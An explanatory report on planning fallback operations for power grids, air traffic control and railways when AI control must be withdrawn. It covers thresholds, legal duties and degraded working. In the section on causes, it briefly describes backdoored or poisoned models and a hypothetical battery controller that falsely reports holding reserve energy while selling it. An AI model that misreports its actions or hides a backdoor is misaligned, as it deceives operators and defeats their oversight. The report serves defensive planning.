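# Planning fallback operations for critical infrastructure when AI control must be withdrawn

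## What does it mean to withdraw AI control from infrastructure?

Withdrawing AI control means taking away an AI system's authority to act on a working service, such as a power grid or an air traffic network, while the service continues. For example, a grid control room might use software trained on years of weather and demand data to work out which power stations should run the next day and how much each should produce. Suppose a manager tells the shift at two in the afternoon to stop using it, perhaps because the vendor has found a fault or a regulator has ordered it. The software is still running and its screens look normal, and the power stays on because nothing physical has changed. But the shift now has to plan the evening peak some other way, and mostly with the stations the software picked the day before, because a large steam plant that nobody told to warm up that morning cannot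 help by six o'clock.

Railways and air traffic services have long had rules for working without their normal equipment. Each set of rules describes a *degraded mode*, a specified way of running the service at reduced capacity. These rules were mostly written for failures such as broken signals and lost radar, not for a decision to stop trusting software that still works.

### The layers of control

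Engineers use the term *operational technology* (OT) for the computers and devices that monitor or control physical equipment such as valves, switches, signals and breakers. They arrange it in layers, as in an electricity grid. Protective devices form the bottom layer. A relay measures the current on a line and opens a breaker within a fraction of a second if the line short-circuits, regardless of what was planned for that line. Local automatic controllers, the next layer, each keep a single machine near a setting. For example, a governor lets more steam into a turbine when the grid's frequency falls. Supervisory control covers a whole plant or region, with operators in a control room who watch the measurements and send commands to the local controllers. The top layer, planning and optimisation, determines hours or days ahead which generators will run.

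Each layer operates on a slower timescale than the one beneath it, and if it is withdrawn, the layers below can usually keep running for a while on its last instructions. So the higher an AI system sits, the longer operators usually have before its absence causes problems.

*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), guidance from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight other agencies, lists AI uses by level of the Purdue model, an established scheme that runs from field devices (0) to business networks (4 and 5). The table sorts the guidance's entries into the four layers above. The entries include both established and potential uses, so they are not a survey of current use.

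| Layer | Example on a grid | Typical time to act | AI uses in CISA's catalogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protective and field devices | Relay that opens a breaker | Fractions of a second | Source of training data; no AI decisions |
| Local automatic controllers | Turbine governor | Seconds | Small pre-trained models that spot anomalies, balance load or hold a known safe state |
| Supervisory control | Regional control room | Seconds to minutes | Models that detect early signs of equipment trouble and alert operators |
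| Planning and optimisation | Day-ahead generator schedule | Hours to days | Maintenance forecasts, recommendations to operators, workflow tools |

Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, typically appear only at the business levels. The AI at lower levels consists mostly of predictive models that estimate a quantity or flag anything unusual.

The clearest recent deployment is in the planning layer of US air traffic control. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs the service, introduced a system called SMART around Washington, D.C., on September 21, 2026, and extended it in November to all 22 centers that manage en route traffic. According to *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide* (Ryan, 2026), the software combines about 200 data streams, including weather, flight paths and controller staffing, to find congestion before it develops. FAA specialists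 in Washington analyze the results and send scheduling recommendations to a national command center in Virginia. The command center forwards them to individual facilities, where local managers decide whether to use them and controllers still keep the aircraft apart.

Power companies use AI in the same layer. *NextEra, Santee Cooper Point to Real Dollar Savings From AI Deployments* (Larson, 2026) reports that these two US utilities attribute $20 million in savings to dispatch optimisation (choosing which generators produce how much) and up to $100,000 an hour to forecasting. *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand* (Wilden, 2026) says utilities already use AI to forecast demand and rank maintenance jobs. According to *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (Larson, 2026), the US energy department is funding tools closer to the control room, which would support grid operators in real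 time, but this funding does not mean that the tools are already used to run a grid.

### Advice, habitual acceptance and direct action

How much authority an AI system has is a separate matter from the layer it works in. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) describes four ways of dividing work between people and AI in critical infrastructure. Under full automation, the system acts without routine human involvement. Sharma and Pursiainen think this suits jobs like balancing electrical load within milliseconds, where people are too slow. With a human "on the loop", the system acts by itself while a supervisor watches and can interrupt. With a human "in the loop", it cannot proceed until somebody approves. A human "in command" sets the goals and limits within which it operates. The paper is conceptual and tests none of this on a working system, but the distinction it treats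 as crucial, between being able to override an action and having to approve it, is the right starting point.

The distinction between AI advice and AI control can become less clear with use. A dispatcher who approves 99 out of 100 recommendations, spending a few seconds on each, is formally a gatekeeper, but in practice the software writes the schedule and the dispatcher catches the occasional blunder. When planning a withdrawal, it makes sense to count this as *AI control*, meaning that an AI system's outputs change what the infrastructure does, either directly or through staff who normally accept them.

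It is hard to tell whether SMART meets that description. On paper it is clearly an adviser, with several groups of people between the software and any aircraft. Knowing how often local managers reject its recommendations would settle the question, but the results Ryan reports count only rerouted flights.

Evidence of AI acting directly is more limited. In Dragos' *Preparing Critical Infrastructure for the AI Revolution* (2026), Robert M. Lee, the industrial security company's chief executive, writes that early adopters are putting AI controllers straight into operations. He mentions some early use of AI agents, software that takes actions by itself, to make decisions at sites such as battery, solar and wind farms. Lee is well placed to know, but he names no sites, and Dragos sells monitoring for these environments.

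The work of withdrawal depends on the AI's role. If the AI only advises and staff still make the decisions, the operator tells them to ignore its advice. If staff have grown used to approving that advice, they must start making the decisions themselves, and may be slower at it than expected. If the AI acts directly, someone has to cut off its ability to send commands and have a *fallback controller* (the simpler automation or staff that will take over) ready at that moment.

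### Why losing an adviser can cost capacity

Withdrawing an AI system can reduce capacity even if the system only advises and doesn't itself open breakers or clear aircraft to land. The quality of a plan affects how much of the physical equipment operators are willing to use.

In a hypothetical example, a grid has 10,000 megawatts of generation and an AI forecast of peak demand that is never more than 2% too low. The operator can safely accept a forecast peak of about 9,800 megawatts, since 9,800 plus 2% is just under 10,000. If the operator withdraws the AI and returns to a method that can be 5% too low, the highest safe forecast drops to about 9,520 megawatts. The operator can then promise about 280 megawatts less, even though no power station has closed, and must find that power elsewhere or ask customers to use less.

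Air traffic control is similar. In OPB's *The FAA wants to reboot the nation's airspace* (2026), FAA administrator Bryan Bedford says predictive analysis can prevent bottlenecks with relatively small changes to schedules and routes. Without the predictions, staff are more likely to discover a bottleneck after it has formed, when small changes no longer suffice and they have to hold or divert aircraft. Bedford also says that no FAA facility has a unified view of the entire national airspace. If SMART comes to supply that view, staff will lose both the view and the advice when it is withdrawn.

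Withdrawing SMART today would lose very little, by the FAA's own figures. By November 10, it had helped reroute 180 flights, saving an average of 10 minutes each. That is fewer than four flights a day over about fifty days, and a total saving of thirty hours of flying time, nearly all of it from the Washington trial.

Withdrawing AI control becomes more disruptive once people depend on the capacity it adds. In a short public description, *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)*, the FAA expects the system to speed recovery from bad weather and create capacity for new airlines, cargo operators and new kinds of aircraft. Once airlines have sold tickets against that extra capacity, going back to the old way of planning means cancelling flights. An operator who measures the disruption from withdrawal in the first months after installation will therefore get a low estimate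 that goes out of date. New York State's auditors seem to have had this problem in mind for electricity. Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector* reports that their review of utilities' AI use cited a risk in "growing dependency".

Withdrawing AI control can raise costs without reducing *throughput*, the amount of work handled per unit of time. The savings at NextEra and Santee Cooper are in dollars. A utility that gives up its dispatch optimiser may still supply every customer but burn more expensive fuel, which is unwelcome but not an emergency. Planners need to know whether withdrawal would reduce throughput or only raise costs.

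### How withdrawal differs from failure

Withdrawing AI control means deliberately removing an AI system's authority to act, whether or not the system still works. Operators do not choose a failure, in which the system stops or its output becomes obvious nonsense. For example, the UK's flight-planning software, which was not AI, shut down in August 2023.

Members of Congress have raised both worries about SMART, withdrawal and failure. On October 9, 2026, more than two dozen members called on the FAA to suspend it until the agency had answered questions about safety evaluation, training and oversight. Their request did not depend on the software having failed. The FAA expanded the system anyway. *Lawmakers Question FAA's Nationwide AI Rollout* (Ryan, 2026) reports that on November 24 a group of 24 House Democrats asked, among other things, what safeguards would keep air traffic control going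 if SMART had an outage. The FAA had already said, in connection with a separate breakdown, that SMART does not feed information directly into the air traffic control system. That is reassuring about collisions, but it leaves open what would happen to the schedule without SMART.

Withdrawal is in some ways easier to handle than failure. The operator can often choose the time, call in extra staff beforehand, and withdraw control from one function or region at a time. The AI system may keep running with no authority so that staff can compare its output with their own. But Lee asks what happens to operations if an AI product and its data disappear overnight, for instance because the vendor goes bankrupt. In that case, the loss is as sudden as a failure but has none of the technical symptoms.

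The AI's earlier outputs make withdrawal harder because they can remain in use after it is disconnected. In the control room of the opening example, yesterday's schedule is still in force. Maintenance crews may be taking a line out of service this week because a model ranked it as urgent. CISA's guidance also considers AI that updates control logic, the rules a controller follows. If such a system is disconnected, the controller keeps following the last version it received. Other software may be using the AI's forecasts as input, and without new ones it will either stop or continue with old ones.

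An AI system's past decisions can stand if it is being replaced only because a competitor's model is cheaper. But if somebody doubts the AI's judgement, those decisions are in doubt too, and staff have to find and check them while running the service by a less familiar method. One expert told Wilden that most power companies would be unable to reconstruct which data an AI system had used, what it had done and why. A complete log of the system's actions is therefore part of the fallback equipment.

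### Simpler automation, manual working and the safe stop

An operator withdrawing AI control has three options. The first is to hand the job to simpler automation, either fixed rules or the older optimisation program that the AI replaced, if that program is still installed and supplied with current data. The second is to have people do the work by hand. The third is to bring the process to a safe stop, where it needs no further control. Official guidance on AI in operational technology calls for the ability to revert to traditional automation or manual working, and does not assume that stopping is always possible.

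Stopping is generally safe for a train. Braking requires no plan or forecast, and a train standing on track that the signalling protects will not hit anything. Passengers will be annoyed at first and distressed after a few hours, but stopping gives the controllers time to think.

A whole power grid cannot be stopped safely. Supply has to match demand second by second, and stopping the entire system means a blackout, which cuts off the hospitals, water pumps and telephone masts that depend on it. Restarting is slow because most power stations need outside electricity before they can produce any. Operators can safely stop parts of a grid, though. If they distrust the AI running a battery farm, they can disconnect the farm as long as other plants have enough spare output to replace it. Each further disconnection uses up more of that spare output, until no more parts can be stopped safely.

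Aircraft in flight are the most extreme case, since each one has to keep moving until it lands and has limited fuel. Air traffic managers can, however, keep more aircraft from taking off. The FAA's *Section 13. Ground Stop(s)* defines a ground stop as a process that requires aircraft meeting given criteria to remain on the ground, and lists it among the most restrictive methods. It is a form of *demand restriction*, which means limiting the work admitted to a system so that whoever is in control can handle it.

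The FAA imposed a nationwide ground stop on November 13, 2026, after radar data and radio communications became unreliable. AI had no known part in this. Officials blamed overloaded switches and routers in old telecommunications equipment, and the FAA later traced the trouble to a flood of data from two sites, according to Halldale's *FAA Statement on Nationwide Ground Stop* (2026). The order took effect at about 3:54 p.m. Eastern time and lasted until 8:15. More than 3,500 aircraft were already in the air, according to Ryan's *FAA Rules Out SMART AI System as Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop* (2026), and by 7:05 p.m. at least 827 flights had diverted. Airlines later canceled thousands more, according to PBS News' *Thousands of flights canceled as airlines work to recover* (2026). Holding departures did not help the aircraft already flying. Controllers still had to guide each one to a runway,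 and fortunately they had not lost radar or radio completely.

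## When should AI control be withdrawn, and who decides?

An operator might withdraw an AI system because it performs badly, because an attacker has tampered with it, or because staff suspect it of misbehaving. The supplier might also disappear, or a government might order the system's removal. The cause determines how long staff have to prepare and how much of the AI's recent work they must check, so a plan written for one cause can fail for another.

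### Causes, warning and trust

Poor performance usually gives the most warning, if somebody is measuring it. CISA's guidance describes *drift*, in which a model becomes less accurate because its inputs no longer resemble its training data. For example, the error of a demand-forecasting model trained before a city installed heat pumps might rise from 2% to 4% over a winter. An operator who plots the errors can see the trend weeks ahead and schedule the withdrawal for a quiet Sunday. Until then, staff can keep using the forecasts with a correction, because they know roughly how large the errors are.

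An attack may give no warning. Sharma and Pursiainen note that an attacker can poison a model's data or implant a backdoor, a hidden flaw that leaves the model working normally until something triggers it. A good record is therefore no evidence that the model is safe. Staff have to distrust everything the AI has produced since the intrusion, and they often won't know when it happened. They also have to check whether the attacker reached the fallback controller. If the older optimisation program runs on the same server as the AI, one cause could disable both the AI and its backup, which is called a *common-mode failure*.

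Suspected misbehaviour is the hardest cause to judge. The AI appears to be doing something other than what the operator asked, but there is no known fault or intrusion. For example, a battery controller might keep reporting that it is holding energy in reserve for emergencies while the meters show that it has been selling that energy. The cause could be a badly specified goal, a faulty sensor or something worse, and the AI's own explanation isn't enough to determine which. CISA suggests checking AI outputs against other evidence, such as voltage readings, vibration or temperature sensors, and the operators' own senses. Because vendors may learn of the problem first, CISA also asks them to tell customers about any sign that their AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action.

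Losing the supplier doesn't make the AI's past work any worse, but that work goes out of date. Yesterday's forecast is still useful for tonight but nearly useless for next week. A cloud failure comes without warning, while a bankruptcy may be in the business news for weeks beforehand. CISA tells operators to ask whether a product can run on their own premises or without a constant connection to the vendor. A product that can do either gives the operator a *buffer*, meaning stored data, stock or spare margin that keeps a service going for a while after it loses its normal controller.

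When a legal order requires the withdrawal, its terms set how much warning operators get. The AI's recent outputs are usually as reliable as they were before the order, since it may have nothing to do with their quality.

### A withdrawal by government order

On February 27, 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using technology from Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. Anthropic had refused to drop contract terms against using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. According to PBS's *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech over AI safety dispute*, most agencies had to stop immediately, but the Pentagon got six months because it had already embedded Claude in military platforms. The Pentagon issued its own removal order on March 6. It required removal "as soon as practical" and within 180 days at most, according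 to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

The government issued the order because of what the supplier might do later, not because of a malfunction. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) quotes the appeals court's view that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it performing national-security functions. An infrastructure operator could have the same worry about any supplier that can update a model remotely.

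The order also applied to companies outside the government. Taft's *U.S. Government Bans Use of Anthropic Products* quotes a directive from Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that no contractor, supplier or partner of the US military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Read literally, this would have included a power company that supplies an army base, even if the company used Claude only to plan maintenance.

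The courts then disagreed. On August 27 a California judge found the measures unlawful and permanently blocked them, but she left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*). On September 25 an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's exclusion of Claude under a separate procurement law. A company that received the directive in February had to decide what to do long before either ruling.

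Claude was not running a power grid or a railway, so the case is evidence about notice periods but not about accidents. The organisation that had embedded Claude most deeply got the longest notice. Infrastructure operators can't count on the same treatment, but an operator that has documented how long a safe changeover takes can at least use that record to negotiate its notice period.

### When several operators withdraw at once

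Infrastructure operators that rely on the same AI model could all have to withdraw it from control at once, for instance after its supplier announces a serious flaw. Their fallback plans may then conflict. For example, six electricity companies might each need 20 extra planners to work without the AI, and each might plan to get them from the same contracting firm, which has 40 suitable people. The firm could meet the needs of any two companies, but all six would need 120 planners, so on average each would get a third of what it planned for.

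The same problem applies to other kinds of help. A grid operator short of power would normally buy some from its neighbours, but neighbours that have just lost their own forecasts will keep more in reserve. Small operators are likely to do worst. Cybersecurity Dive reports that many infrastructure providers, especially in the water sector, have very small security budgets and no dedicated security staff.

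Operators may not know that they share a model, because two vendors can build different products on the same one. CISA's guidance recommends requiring vendors to disclose how their products embed AI and where the models are hosted. If a regulator collected these disclosures, it could see which companies would have to withdraw AI control at the same time and check whether their fallback plans rely on the same people.

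A regulator could also arrange for companies to withdraw AI control in turn. Those whose AI acts directly on equipment would probably go first, while those whose AI only gives advice could wait a day or two and check that advice more carefully. Companies that withdraw later would bear the risk for longer and may reasonably object. Staggering withdrawals makes little sense if an attacker is already using the flaw.

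### Weighing harm against the cost of fallback

An operator should withdraw an AI system when the expected harm of continuing exceeds the expected cost of fallback. The expected harm is the probability that continuing leads to harm, multiplied by the size of that harm. The cost of fallback includes lost service and overtime, and also the accidents that people or simpler equipment might cause. In symbols, with *p* for the probability, *H* for the harm and *C* for the cost of fallback, the operator withdraws when

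*p* × *H* > *C*, or equivalently when *p* > *C* / *H*.

Suppose a faulty AI could cause a blackout costing £500m. Manual operation until engineers finish their investigation would cost £4m in extra fuel, overtime and lost service. It also carries a 0.5% chance of an accident costing £200m, which adds an expected £1m. The expected cost of fallback is therefore £5m, so the operator should withdraw the AI if it thinks the chance of the blackout is higher than 1% (£5m divided by £500m).

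Now suppose the operator prepares by keeping the older optimisation program supplied with current data and giving staff regular practice. This reduces the service costs to £0.8m and the chance of an accident to 0.1%. Fallback now costs £1m, so the threshold falls to 0.2%. The operator can therefore act on much weaker evidence, even though the AI is no more dangerous than before.

With a low threshold, most withdrawals will turn out to have been unnecessary. If an operator withdraws AI control whenever the probability of harm reaches exactly 1%, the system would have done no harm in 99 cases out of 100. Those 100 withdrawals cost £500m, the same as the blackout they prevent. With a threshold of 0.2%, 499 withdrawals out of 500 are unnecessary. If managers treat each of these as a mistake, staff will soon start waiting too long to withdraw control.

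Nobody in a control room can tell a 0.2% chance from a 1% chance, so the calculation is more useful beforehand, when engineers can turn it into events that staff will recognise. Engineers might decide that AI control should be withdrawn after three consecutive days of forecast errors above 5%, or after a single command outside the permitted range. Some cases don't need a precise estimate. If security staff find an intruder on the AI's server, the probability of harm might be 5% or 20%, but either is far above the threshold.

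Timing also matters, because fallback is cheaper when demand is low. A suspicion of 0.5% might not justify withdrawing before the evening peak, when fallback costs £5m, but would justify it at three in the morning if fallback then cost £1m. However, a handover that starts too late can't be completed safely.

The operator can also withdraw only part of the AI's authority. At a 0.5% chance of the blackout, the expected harm is £2.5m, too little to justify a full withdrawal costing £5m. But if requiring staff to approve every command costs £0.5m and removes four-fifths of the risk, it avoids £2m of expected harm, four times its cost.

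### Could withdrawal be more dangerous than continuing?

Critics of a quick withdrawal can argue that it replaces a possibly faulty system with people who are out of practice. Sharma and Pursiainen note that stress and information overload impair human judgement in a crisis. CISA warns that staff who rely on AI may lose the skills to work without it.

The objection is sometimes correct. If the staff in the example had never practised, the chance of a £200m accident might be 5% instead of 0.5%. The expected accident cost would be £10m, fallback would cost £14m in total, and the threshold would rise to 2.8%. An operator with a 2% suspicion about the AI should then keep it running for now, although the same suspicion would be enough to withdraw it if the staff were well practised.

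| Situation | Expected cost of fallback | Withdraw if the chance of a £500m harm exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Well-prepared operator | £1m | 0.2% |
| Operator in the first example | £5m | 1% |
| Staff who have never practised | £14m | 2.8% |
| First example, but neighbouring operators withdraw too and costs triple | £15m | 3% |

The last row could mislead, because a fault that affects every operator at once could also cause more than £500m of harm. If the harm triples as well, the threshold goes back to 1%.

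Even where withdrawing AI control is too dangerous, that justifies keeping it only for a while. Manual working is probably most dangerous at first, when staff are unfamiliar with it, and they can reduce the danger by practising or by taking on less work. The risk from a faulty AI accumulates for as long as it stays in control, so a 2% monthly chance of harm becomes about 22% over a year. An operator who decides against withdrawal should therefore set a date to reconsider and make the fallback safer in the meantime.

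For jobs too fast for people, such as millisecond load balancing, the fallback has to be simpler automation. Without it, an operator can only trust the AI or disconnect the equipment it controls.

### What the official guidance recommends

The guidance that CISA and its partner agencies published in December 2025 tells operators to "identify and deploy thresholds for defaulting back to non-AI systems", for example when AI output falls below set levels of performance and safety. It also recommends adding instructions for bypassing or replacing the AI to existing safety and incident procedures. Contracts should specify when AI features can be switched on or off, and the operator should hold that control. The guidance urges particular caution with AI that acts directly on equipment, because problems can escalate before operators notice them.

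This advice is sensible, but it gives no figures for the thresholds, which leaves the operator to set them. Performance thresholds are also much better at catching drift than attacks, since a model with a backdoor can meet all of them until someone activates the backdoor. An operator therefore needs triggers that don't depend on performance, such as a supplier's warning or evidence of an intruder.

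Nobody has to follow the guidance. Its disclaimer states that it imposes no requirements and that all actions taken under it are voluntary.

### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act goes further, but most of the relevant duties do not apply yet. They cover "high-risk" systems, which include AI used as a safety component in road traffic, critical digital infrastructure and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. The duties were due to start on August 2, 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law that took effect on July 27, postponed them for these systems until December 2, 2027.

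Once they apply, Article 14 will require designs that let people oversee and interrupt a system. Standard Intelligence's *Break glass*, a compliance guide, quotes the Act's phrase for this, "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure". Under Article 15, robustness may be achieved through redundancy, which may include backup or fail-safe plans, but the article doesn't require a backup plan. The July amendments changed neither article.

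The deployer, the organisation that uses the AI system, is responsible for stopping its use. According to the European Commission's text of *Article 26*, deployers must assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. If a deployer has reason to think that using the system as instructed may present a risk, as the Act defines it, the deployer must suspend its use and inform the supplier and the national authority without undue delay. This duty does not depend on whether the fallback is safer. An operator whose staff have never practised the fallback could therefore be legally required to switch to it even when switching is expected to do more harm than continuing, which is another reason to prepare the fallback early.

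The amended Act also leaves considerable gaps. AI used only for non-safety purposes, such as improving performance or efficiency, doesn't count as a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety. A program that saves a power company fuel is probably outside the rules, while one that decides how much reserve power to hold may well be inside them. Operators and regulators could argue about many programs in between.

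Older systems are largely exempt too. If a private company installs a high-risk system before December 2027, the duties apply only if the design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 whether or not their design changes. Private operators therefore have some incentive to install systems early and then avoid major changes.

Since August 2026 the European Commission has also had enforcement powers over general-purpose models, the large models on which other companies build products. Under *Article 93*, it can request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and it may hold a structured dialogue with the provider first. The request would go to the provider rather than to the power companies that depend on the model. Those companies could all lose the model at once and learn of the loss from their suppliers. National authorities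 still supervise the AI systems used in critical infrastructure, so an operator may have to deal with decisions from both the Commission and national authorities.

Montana considered a much more direct rule, which came close to a legal duty to prepare for withdrawal. As introduced, the Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) would have required anyone using AI to control critical infrastructure to be able to disable the AI and return to human control within a reasonable time. Operators would also have had to consider the disruption a shutdown might cause, and to review a fallback plan every year and test it.

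Legislators removed all of this before the governor signed the bill on April 16, 2025, according to MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* (2025). The enacted law requires only that the operator write a reasonable risk management policy after deploying the AI. A plan prepared under federal requirements is enough to comply.

The Act may even make an ordered withdrawal harder. State restrictions on the private use of computing that infringe property or free-expression rights must be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored" to a compelling government interest. The original bill's list of such interests included the ability to shut down AI and return infrastructure to human control. The enacted version replaced this with ensuring that operators develop a risk management policy. The list is not exhaustive, so a regulator could still argue that public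 safety justifies an order, but might have to do so in court.

### Who gives the order

The shift supervisor should be able to withdraw the AI immediately, without asking permission, when one of the agreed triggers occurs. A senior operations manager, who has time to arrange staff, can decide on a planned withdrawal, such as one for gradual drift. Regulators and courts may order a withdrawal, and the supplier may switch off the service. Others, such as the members of Congress who wanted the FAA to suspend SMART, can only request a withdrawal.

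An operator has to decide beforehand who can withdraw the AI, partly because getting approval takes time. If a supervisor needs approval from three managers and takes 20 minutes to reach each one, an hour passes before the handover starts. Disagreement adds to the delay. The security team may want the AI off the network while the operations team wants to wait until after the evening peak, and the supplier may insist nothing is wrong. A written rule can specify whose view prevails. It is reasonable to let any one of several named people withdraw the AI and to require a more senior decision to restore it.

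Blame is another reason, because a supervisor who withdraws the AI causes a visible £5m cost, while nobody can see the blackout it may have prevented. Nearly all withdrawals near the threshold will look unnecessary afterwards, so a supervisor who expects criticism will hesitate. The operator should promise in writing not to punish anyone who acts on an agreed trigger.

The company's interests can also differ from the public's. In the earlier example, fallback costs the company £5m, but customers would bear most of the £500m cost of a blackout. If the company would pay only £50m of that, its threshold for withdrawal is 10%, ten times the threshold based on everyone's losses. This is a strong argument for a regulator to approve the triggers in advance or to have its own power to order a withdrawal.

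However, a regulator knows less than the control room operators about the state of the network, and an order to disconnect the AI at five in the afternoon could cause the blackout it was meant to prevent. It would be safer for the regulator to decide whether the AI must be withdrawn and set a deadline, and for the operators to choose the hour and the sequence. The Pentagon's order to remove Claude took roughly this form, requiring action as soon as practical and within 180 days at most. For a suspected attack on a grid, the limit might have to be a few hours.

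## How do railways keep trains moving when signalling or automatic driving fails?

When a railway loses its signals, staff stop the trains and then restart them a few at a time, making the checks that equipment normally makes. An operator who has just withdrawn an AI system may face a similar job and will need a slower way of working that staff can begin at once. The railway cases below all involve conventional equipment, such as broken points and failed radio links, not AI.

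### How signalling keeps trains apart

A fast train can need more than a kilometre to stop, often further than its driver can see. Railways therefore divide the line into *block sections* and normally allow only one train into each. On many lines a *track circuit* detects the train by passing a small current along the rails, which the train's wheels short out. A broken cable also cuts off the current, so an empty section shows as occupied, which is inconvenient but safe.

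Junctions need further protection. *Points* are movable rails that direct a train onto one track or another, and a train can derail if they are in the wrong position or move beneath it. The *interlocking* is the logic that prevents a signaller from clearing a signal while the points are wrongly set or a conflicting train has permission to move.

A *movement authority* is permission for a train to go as far as a particular place. A driver may get it from a trackside signal, from a screen in the cab or, when both fail, by speaking to the signaller.

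When signalling equipment fails, it normally stops trains, according to *Command, Control and Signalling* (2025) by Britain's rail regulator, the Office of Rail and Road (ORR). This controls the immediate danger, but much of the remaining risk comes afterwards, when staff get trains moving again using fallback procedures known as degraded working. Few engineering controls are left by then, so safety depends on people following the procedures and communicating clearly. ORR calls degraded working "inherently less reliable in controlling risks" and wants railways to avoid it as far as possible.

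An AI system would probably work above all this, in traffic management software, which predicts where trains will conflict and proposes changes to the plan. If an operator withdrew it, the interlocking would still keep trains apart while signallers chose the order of trains themselves. This would probably cause delays, although losing the planning software can also bring trains to a halt, as it did in the Netherlands in 2022. Operators would need the more demanding procedures described next only if they stopped trusting the equipment that determines whether a line is clear.

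### A points failure under Britain's rules

When signalling equipment fails, British signallers follow module TS11 of the national rule book, *Failure of, or work on, signalling equipment* (2024), published by the Rail Safety and Standards Board (RSSB). Suppose a set of electrically powered points outside a station stops reporting its position. The interlocking can't confirm that the route is safe, so the signal in front of the points stays red, with a train waiting at it.

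The signaller must first make the railway safe by keeping that signal red and holding back any other train that might be in danger. The signaller then tells neighbouring signallers and the operations control room, and enters the details in a log called the Train Register.

The fault may be only in the display, with the points still working. TS11 lists checks for this, such as whether the signaller can still clear the protecting signal and whether that signal returns to red behind a train. If every check passes, trains can run normally. But if the data link between the signal box and the interlocking has failed, the signaller must not rely on the display for that area, even if it looks fine.

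If the points really have failed, a *points operator* has to go to the track, or a *route-setting agent* if the failure is complex. The agent must write down which points to set, and in which position, before moving any. The signaller tells whoever goes which points have failed and which lines are still open, and asks whether the points are damaged or obstructed and whether the motor is still running. At a large junction, the signaller may split the area between several agents, each of whom must know exactly which points are theirs.

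The points operator then moves the points by hand. If the equipment now confirms their position, the signaller can clear the signal and the train leaves as usual. Otherwise, the points operator secures the points with a clip, which clamps the movable rail in place, and a scotch, a wedge that stops it shifting. Points that the train will pass from the converging side need only the scotch. The points operator tells the signaller when the points are secure.

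The signaller may authorise the driver to pass the red signal only at this point. Before the first train moves, the signaller must also stop any train on a line that could become obstructed, because the interlocking no longer prevents conflicts.

To return to normal working after a technician reports that the points work, staff wait for trains to pass clear, remove the clips and scotches, and restore the power. The signaller then operates the points while someone at the trackside checks that they move correctly. If they do, the signaller tells that person that normal working is resuming and logs the time. Requiring this test as well as the technician's report is a sensible rule for restoring any kind of control.

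RSSB also lets signallers keep using equipment that still works. If a signal won't clear but every track circuit on the route shows clear, the signaller may let a driver pass it, provided the previous train is far enough ahead and no conflicting train has permission to move. However, the signaller may not ask a technician to override a failed track circuit so that the signal turns green. A driver who sees green assumes that the equipment has checked the line, whereas a driver given permission to pass a red signal knows that it hasn't. Staff who work with an AI system need the same kind of warning when a substitute replaces its normal output.

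### From automatic driving to the driver's own eyes

Newer lines use the European Train Control System (ETCS), which sends movement authorities to a computer on the train. The computer shows the driver how fast and how far the train may go, and applies the brakes if the driver exceeds either limit. The computer has several modes, which differ in how much it can check and how much it leaves to the driver.

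| ETCS mode | What the on-board computer does | What the driver does |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic driving | Accelerates and brakes, within limits that ETCS enforces | Monitors, and takes over if automatic driving fails |
| Full supervision | Enforces speed and the end of the movement authority | Drives within those limits |
| On sight | Enforces a lower speed and the end of the authority | Looks for obstructions and stays ready to stop |
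| Staff responsible | Enforces a maximum speed and sometimes a distance | Checks the line ahead and follows the signaller's instructions |
| Trip | Applies the emergency brake | Contacts the signaller before moving again |

In Britain, a signaller who can't issue a full-supervision authority may issue an on-sight one, after checking that the line is clear to the end of the authority and for a safety margin beyond it. If that also fails and the line has ordinary lineside signals, the signaller checks whether the train can run on those. As a last resort, the signaller instructs the driver to pass the end of the authority. This is a *staged reversion*, a move to simpler control in planned steps that each give up only the functions the equipment can no longer perform.

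Losing radio contact is harder to handle, because the train may be safe where it is. The European Railway Agency's *Degraded situations (DEG)*, part of a handbook for ETCS drivers, lists three reactions when messages stop arriving for longer than a set time: an emergency stop, ordinary braking, or no action. Each country chooses one. If the train brakes to a standstill and no new movement authority has arrived, the old one now extends only to the train's current position, and the driver needs the signaller's permission to go on. Old instructions therefore have a time limit, which AI-written schedules often lack.

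Automatic driving is the easiest function to remove. If the automatic driving unit loses its connection to ETCS, the train changes to whichever ETCS mode applies, and the driver takes over with the same speed and distance protection as before. The screen shows that automatic driving has failed and, if possible, a warning sounds for five seconds. This works because separate units drive the train and enforce its limits. An AI controller would be much easier to withdraw if its operator had also kept it separate from the system that enforces its limits.

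Manual driving may still reduce the number of trains a line can carry. ORR notes that automatic driving, which Britain's main line has used on the Thameslink route through central London since 2018, typically brakes later and harder to fit in more trains. If human drivers brake earlier, each train occupies the track slightly longer, and a timetable planned around automatic braking may no longer fit.

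### What block working can carry

The loss is much greater when staff have to clear each section by hand. Suppose a line normally runs a train every three minutes, which is 20 an hour. After a failure, the signaller allows only one train at a time through a 10 km stretch. At 80 km/h a train takes 7.5 minutes to cover it, and the messages needed to confirm that the line is clear and authorise the next train take another 2.5 minutes. The stretch therefore handles one train every 10 minutes, or six an hour. In general,

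trains per hour = 60 / (running time + message time), with both times in minutes.

The line has lost 70% of its throughput, although each train still moves at a reasonable speed. Most of the loss comes from the length of the section. If the stretch were divided in two, each 5 km section would take 3.75 minutes to run plus 2.5 minutes for messages. The line could then carry nearly ten trains an hour, but only if drivers received each new authority before they had to stop for it.

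| Arrangement, one direction only | Minutes per train | Trains per hour | Signaller's message time per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal signalling | 3 | 20 | None |
| One 10 km section | 10 | 6 | 15 minutes |
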